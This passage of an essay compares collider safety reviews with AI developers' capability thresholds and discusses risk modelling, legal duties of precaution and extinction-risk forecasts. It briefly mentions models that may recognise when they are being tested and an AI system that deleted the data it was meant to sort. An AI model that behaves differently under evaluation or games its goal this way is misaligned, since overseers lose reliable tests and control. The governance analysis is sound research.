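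This is a better safety case than Brookhaven's, because the conclusion no longer depends on Hawking radiation alone. But Ellis and colleagues did not adopt Kent's other proposals. They set no acceptable probability and concluded instead that there was no "conceivable" danger. CERN's management commissioned the review, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

The changing arguments could reflect good science, since physicists found a weakness and repaired it. But the verdict stayed the same each time, which one would also expect if nobody had seriously considered stopping. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* says this history suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in a safety argument is not a pessimistic assumption, though it does not mean the LHC is dangerous.

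### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

AI developers have no natural record of advanced AI systems to examine, as collider physicists had with cosmic rays, so they test for dangerous capabilities. In version 1.0 of its scaling policy, published in 2023, the AI company Anthropic sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for biology laboratories. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the danger from biological or similar weapons, or showed a basic ability to copy itself and operate autonomously. Anthropic would then have to introduce stricter safeguards.

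Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, interprets such a policy as a way of measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe. The level is supposed to represent that risk, and test results are the evidence for it. School grades measure ability in a similar way, and both can go wrong if the test measures the wrong thing or different examiners give different results.

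The advantage is that a developer can run the tests before releasing a model, without having to predict what terrorists or hackers will do with it. A clear negative result is reassuring, as it is in tests of whether a flu strain spreads between mammals.

But the risk from a capability also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets are defended, which is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives any group that misuses it a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If 100 groups try each year, the annual risk is about 1 percent. If the developer restricts access so that only one group a year gets through, the risk falls to 0.01 percent, even though the model's test score is the same.

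A developer that knows only the score therefore can't tell whether its safeguards are too weak or much stronger than necessary. The risk can also rise while the capability stays the same, for example because more groups attempt attacks. A threshold applied to one model at a time also misses attacks that combine several models, as well as the cumulative risk that Vredenburgh describes.

The tests can also fail. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something dangerous, but they may be less inventive than real attackers. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that developers may underreport their results. Some thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which companies could interpret very differently.

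Kasirzadeh adds that developers have not justified the numbers they do use. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that preferred a higher figure could put its model at a lower level and avoid the safeguards. Until tests improve, Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the higher levels. Developers would set those thresholds with a larger margin for error, bear the burden of showing that a model is safe, and release it in stages.

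Another response is to return to estimating probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that breaks a scenario into parts: how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage they would do. Experts judge how much a model's test scores should change the estimate for each part, and a computer combines the estimates into a range of likely damage. An alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, which can represent defences as well as attacks.

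These models would include much of what a capability threshold leaves out, but they are not ready to replace it. The number of possible correlations between uncertain quantities grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to forty-five for ten. Experts also struggle to make informed estimates without past cases to learn from. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

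### Two developers in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach this level. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On September 1, it classified Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later, OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

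In August, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for restrictions, much as a regulator would under a cap on the highest credible probability. It did not need to know how likely an attack was. Its response was also graded, since most customers could still use the model for other purposes. But the classification alone does not show whether the restrictions reduced the risk to an acceptable level, because the policy sets a threshold for capability, not for the remaining risk.

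Anthropic's policy changed in the other direction. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the third version of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

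There is a serious argument for this change. If a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, total risk may hardly fall and could even rise. But if several companies at about the same level all reasoned this way, none would pause, however dangerous their models became. A pledge to pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. The change also shows that a voluntary threshold does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

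### Does precaution require states to act?

If voluntary limits are this weak, governments might have to set limits themselves. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues that international law already requires them to.

The paper starts from the claim that experts disagree about the probability of human extinction from AI but generally accept that it is not zero. It argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, the principle and the right would oblige states to regulate AI even before scientists agree on how dangerous it is. The paper adds that existing measures, including the EU's AI Act, do not directly address extinction.

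Lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, as the authors acknowledge. Their starting point, that the chance of extinction from AI is not zero, is also too weak. The chance of a strangelet disaster was not zero, so the same reasoning would have obliged the United States to regulate RHIC as a threat to humanity. The argument needs both evidence that extinction from AI is a serious possibility and a limit on how much risk states may allow. Even then, an obligation to regulate would not determine which measures a government should choose.

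In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Tokson (2024) tries to supply some of that evidence. He divides the risk of extinction into parts that have precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, which helps in judging whether AI could surpass humans more generally. One system deleted the data it was supposed to sort quickly, which shows how a machine's goals can differ from its designers' intentions. And humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Multiplying the estimates for each part gives a rough overall probability.

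When such a risk is more than trivial but nobody can quantify it, Tokson recommends maximin, which he thinks supports early laws such as California's SB 1047, a bill on safety requirements for frontier models that the governor vetoed. But maximin does not clearly support such a law. Basic safety requirements would make extinction less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without them, and maximin would rank the two options equally. Tokson's real reason seems to be that the law would reduce a risk that is too high, which is an argument for a threshold. He also accepts that regulation could be wrong if the lost innovation outweighed the harm it prevented, a trade-off that maximin would not take into account.

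Tokson was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimates are little more than guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers, and astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one. There are no similar past events and no reliable theory for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think animal extinctions, for instance, help anyone predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

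Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong record of forecasting other events. A quarter of the AI experts' estimates were above 12 percent, and a quarter were below 0.25 percent.

A good forecasting record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. She would overstate a 1 in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. But such events hardly ever happen, so her mistakes would barely affect her score. Showing with reasonable confidence that she was the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

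They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these numbers, and they prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They argue that a state cannot justify limits on freedom solely with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

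Their criticism is convincing against anyone who puts 3 percent into a cost-benefit analysis, but weaker against someone who only checks whether the risk exceeds a threshold. Spread over the rest of the century, the forecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 50 billion times Kent's limit for colliders. Even if that estimate were a million times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit. However, almost any guess would exceed a limit that strict, and a guess does not become evidence by exceeding it. A government that wants to rely on a threshold has to use mechanisms and test results to argue that the danger is real.

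Uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own case. They say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The policies they favour are easier to defend because they do some good whatever the risk is. Monitor-and-adapt planning is one way to choose such policies, but they may not be enough if the risk is high.

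### Who set the limits and who checked them

| | Brookhaven | CERN | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the limit? | Nobody | Nobody | Each company, for its own models |
| Who applied it or judged the risk? | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | Five physicists chosen by CERN's management, four of them its own staff | The company |
| What changed? | The wording of the report | The arguments about black holes and strangelets | Access to Astra's cyber capabilities, and Anthropic's pledge to pause |

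The collider reviewers had no threshold to compare their results with, so they could call almost any small number reassuring. A published threshold makes it harder for AI developers to decide afterwards that a worrying result is acceptable. In the case of Astra, a threshold led to real restrictions. But Anthropic's change of policy shows that a company can still move its own threshold when it becomes too burdensome.

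Outsiders had more information in the collider cases. The reviewers published their calculations, so Kent could find the mistakes without help from Brookhaven. But his criticism came too late to have much effect on the decision. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the reviewers revised the report. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

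Outsiders usually need access to the model and test details to check an AI company's conclusion, but the company may have good reasons to keep some of these secret. For example, a full account of how a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend independent evaluation, with different levels of disclosure for different audiences.

According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and requires frontier developers to assess such risks and publish the results. A company therefore can't choose its own definition of a catastrophe, but it still decides how likely one has to be before it stops.
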